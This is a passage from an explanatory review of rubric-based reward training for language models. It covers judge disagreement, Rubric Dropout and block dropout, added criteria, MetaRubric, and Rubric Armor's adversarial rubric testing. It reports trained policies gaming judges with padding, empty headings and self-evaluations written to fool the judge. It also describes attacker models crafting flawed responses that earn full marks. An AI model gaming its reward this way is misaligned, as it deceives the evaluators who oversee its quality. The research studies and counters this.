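In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 15. The percentages slightly exaggerate the conflict because the table omits another 134 pairs in which GPT-5.6-luna had no consistent preference.

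The researchers attribute the conflict to a trade-off in the trained policy's science answers, which were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own verdict also depended on what it was asked. When it graded four general criteria one at a time, it scored the trained policy 12 to 13 points below the base model on the same prompts. In the pairs where it had preferred the trained policy, at most 1% of that policy's answers passed its check for unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the base model's answers.

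Some judges also give higher scores than others. For the appropriateness of the base model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 54.1, GPT-5.6-luna gave 33.7 and Doubao-lite, a model from the training judge's family, gave 78.0. Yet all three scored the policy trained on the weighted sum lower than the base model, by 28.1, 19.3 and 8.2 points respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also ranked 11 models similarly (rank correlation 0.84).

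Scores from a single reference judge are therefore weak evidence of an effect's size, and sometimes of its direction. The evidence for the medical decline is stronger because the decline appeared in scores from several companies' judges. In science, whether training improved the answers depends partly on how much a reader values completeness over focus. A larger panel wouldn't settle this, since it would only combine its members' priorities. Human experts could say what the intended readers want, as they did for Goel and colleagues' research plans.

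Comparing two policies under the same judge removes a bias that affects both equally, but not the judge's preference for something that one policy does more. For instance, in one pair of runs, halving the response limit lowered coverage by 2.8 points when Doubao-lite scored the answers, but by only 0.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same answers.

Narrower questions can produce more consistent verdicts. In CHERRL, five authors independently rated 120 responses for the features that the biased judges rewarded, using a three-point scale from absent to dominant. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 85% of the time on average. Checking for a known fault is therefore fairly dependable, but someone has to suspect the fault first.

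### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, is meant to make cheap ways of meeting a criterion pay less reliably. With a fixed rubric, a template that satisfies "well organised" earns the same credit at every step. Dropout removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

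$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

As before, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict on it. The new term $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if dropout removes it. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation uses every criterion.

All responses to a prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO compares the responses with one another. Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight, and response A meets the first four while response B meets only the first three. If the criteria were selected separately for each response, A might be scored on the last three and get 0.33, while B is scored on the first three and gets 1. With a shared selection, A can never score below B. Sharing also gives every response's score the same denominator, which cancels when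 GRPO standardises the rewards.

Dropout doesn't change which criteria pay on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies the expected advantage of every response by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If dropout removes each criterion with probability 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

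A lead that depends on one criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. Under the formula, the signal is also equally noisy whether a response stands out only because it gives the right emergency advice or only because it includes an empty heading.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens ordinary dropout. In one RubricHub rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an injury of young children, three criteria concern the age at which the injury becomes rare. One requires the response to give the ages, another to explain the decline after about age five, and a third to put the ages in a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A response that covers this point could still earn most of the credit if dropout removed one of these criteria.

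If dropout removes each of $r$ such criteria independently with probability $f$, it removes them all with probability $f^r$, or 12.5% for three criteria and $f = 0.5$. Block dropout instead groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, so the probability of removing all three is 50%. Yang and colleagues form the groups once, before training, using a small language model to compare the criteria's texts.

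### Results at three model sizes

Yang and colleagues tested dropout on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, the reference judge graded their answers on the hard subset of HealthBench or on ResearchQA. In the table, "peak" is the best reference score in the first 600 steps and "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, both in percent:

| Parameters and dropout | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
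|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8 billion, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 billion, 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 4 billion, 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7 billion, 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
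| 1.7 billion, 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Scores late in training were higher with criterion dropout in 11 of the 12 comparisons and equal in the other. Mistaken credit also fell. In science, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the reference judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model when half the criteria were dropped.

The science results are more convincing than the medical ones. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout settings, the medical run with 4 billion parameters and 50% dropout, which had shown the largest medical gain. The late score was 26.2 in the first run but 23.1 in the second, almost the same as the 23.2 without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between identical runs is larger than any medical gain in the table, so those gains could be chance. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is much larger than that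 difference, though it also comes from a single run.

The same uncertainty affects the choice of dropout fraction. For the largest medical model, fractions from 20% to 60% changed the late score by between −0.5 and +2.0 points. Yang and colleagues recommend 30% to 50%, but the differences are too small to show which value is best.

Block dropout's late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's in six comparisons. The largest difference comes from the repeated medical setting, where Yang and colleagues compared the later run of each method, and block dropout scored 25.9 against 23.1 for ordinary dropout. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against 25.1. Still, block dropout did better in all three science comparisons, by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

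Yang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts differ most within a group of responses. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 with no intervention. That difference is also small for single runs.

### Dropout or an earlier stop?

Dropout reduces the late decline in scores much more than it raises the peak. With half the criteria dropped, the largest medical model averaged 30.1% late in training, below the ordinary run's peak of 31.2% around step 240. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would therefore get a slightly better policy than one who used dropout and kept training. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, far above the dropout run's late score of 57.4%.

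Dropout raised some peak science scores, by as much as 3.3 points for the smallest model, but lowered another by 0.6. Each peak is the best of about 30 evaluations, so chance could explain part of these differences.

Dropout's main benefit is to make stopping late less harmful. A developer needs a reference score, or a substitute such as the self-internalization gap, to find the point where quality peaks, but can use dropout without either. Dropout may also help when there is a reason to continue past the peak, such as when one policy trains on several subjects whose quality peaks at different times. Yang and colleagues extended the largest model's runs to two full passes through the data, and the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead. A developer can use both methods, but the results give no reason to replace early stopping with dropout.

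The evaluation was independent of training in two useful ways. The reference judge came from a different company than the training judge, and the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. But every test score came from a rubric, so the evaluation would miss a fault that both sets of criteria leave out.

### Adding criteria against known tricks

Dropout doesn't add criteria, so the simplest remedy for a missing one is to write it. Mahmoud and colleagues report that *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on instruction following, found policies writing artifacts and long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and proposed criteria against such behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that these lists take effort to write. A fixed list also covers only the tricks its writers have already noticed. Other projects add a broader check on whether the response still answers the request, as IntentCheck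 and CALIF do for instruction following.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a broad criterion to the weighted sum, covering whether a response answers the question and stays within its scope. This raised medical appropriateness by 8.2 points without reducing coverage, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna, which took no part in training, gave a smaller gain in appropriateness, from 14.4 to 18.0. Both judges still scored the policy well below the base model.

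The criterion helped even though the training judge applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the base model's answers that had failed the criterion and judged 52% of the failures unwarranted, compared with 67% of failures among answers to which the researchers had added only extra detail. A criterion applied this way could also discourage useful detail.

### Updating the rubric during training

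Some faults appear only after training has changed the policy, so a list of criteria written beforehand will miss them. In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues proposed online rubric elicitation, which derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. *DR Tulu* (2025) also used evolving rubrics to train a model for long research tasks. Wang and colleagues note that methods like these can reduce gaming but don't detect it.

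Writing criteria throughout training requires extra calls to a language model. It also did little to reduce unnecessary or false sentences in Ryu and colleagues' comparison of medical rewards.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric updates both the weights and the wording, but only between stages of training. It first sorts the criteria into groups, partly by importance. A criterion in group $i$ has weight

$$w = \omega\, e^{\tau_i}, \qquad \tau_i \leftarrow \tau_i + \eta\,(L_i - \bar L)$$

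where $\omega$ is the base weight for its level of importance, $\tau_i$ is the group's adjustment, $L_i$ is the policy's failure rate on the group, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the policy fails 60% of the time on one group, the average is 40% and $\eta$ is 0.5. The adjustment then rises by 0.1, which increases the group's weights by about 10.5%. Limits on the adjustment stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same type.

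The second update makes vague criteria more precise. A response can earn credit for "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines vary by region, so MetaRubric might change the criterion to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on separate cases and a further review finds the requirement unchanged. These checks guard against rubrics drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

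Compared with ordinary training under a fixed judge, the method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6.00 to 20.40 points across several models. This is better evidence than another rubric score because padding a response doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

However, the gain can't be credited to the updates alone. MetaRubric also limits credit for unsupported content and gives a reward when a small model can answer factual questions from the response, which could help directly on a test like PubMedQA. It also involves much more work than ordinary rubric training, because the judge gives three scores per criterion instead of one, every prompt has a second version with one fact changed, and each stage ends with another round of grading.

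### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training begins, for example by fuzzing a program verifier or applying ProRubric's edit test to a reward. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for rubrics. An attacking model tries to write a response that meets every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the verifier gives full marks and a separate call to a quality judge confirms the defect. For example, a rubric that checks only the capital would miss the error in a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places France in Asia.

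A repairing model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the rubric keeps its other valid criteria. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses with known preferences. The repaired rubrics favoured the better response in 77.09% of pairs, counting a tie as half, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly. The best earlier method was Zhang, Wang and colleagues' technique of refining a rubric by comparing strong responses, which scored 73.97%. Accuracy fell to 72.80% when the researchers still constructed responses but did not design them to defeat the rubric, so deliberate attacks accounted for much of the gain. In reinforcement learning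 with three policies, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

The benchmark labels provide an independent check on the rubrics, but only for responses that already exist. The attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer all use the same model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so a defect that this model can't detect is likely to survive. A successful round takes at least six model calls, or about 42 per prompt if all seven rounds succeed. The process runs only once, but it makes at most seven attacks on each rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so it had about 80 chances per prompt to find a weakness.
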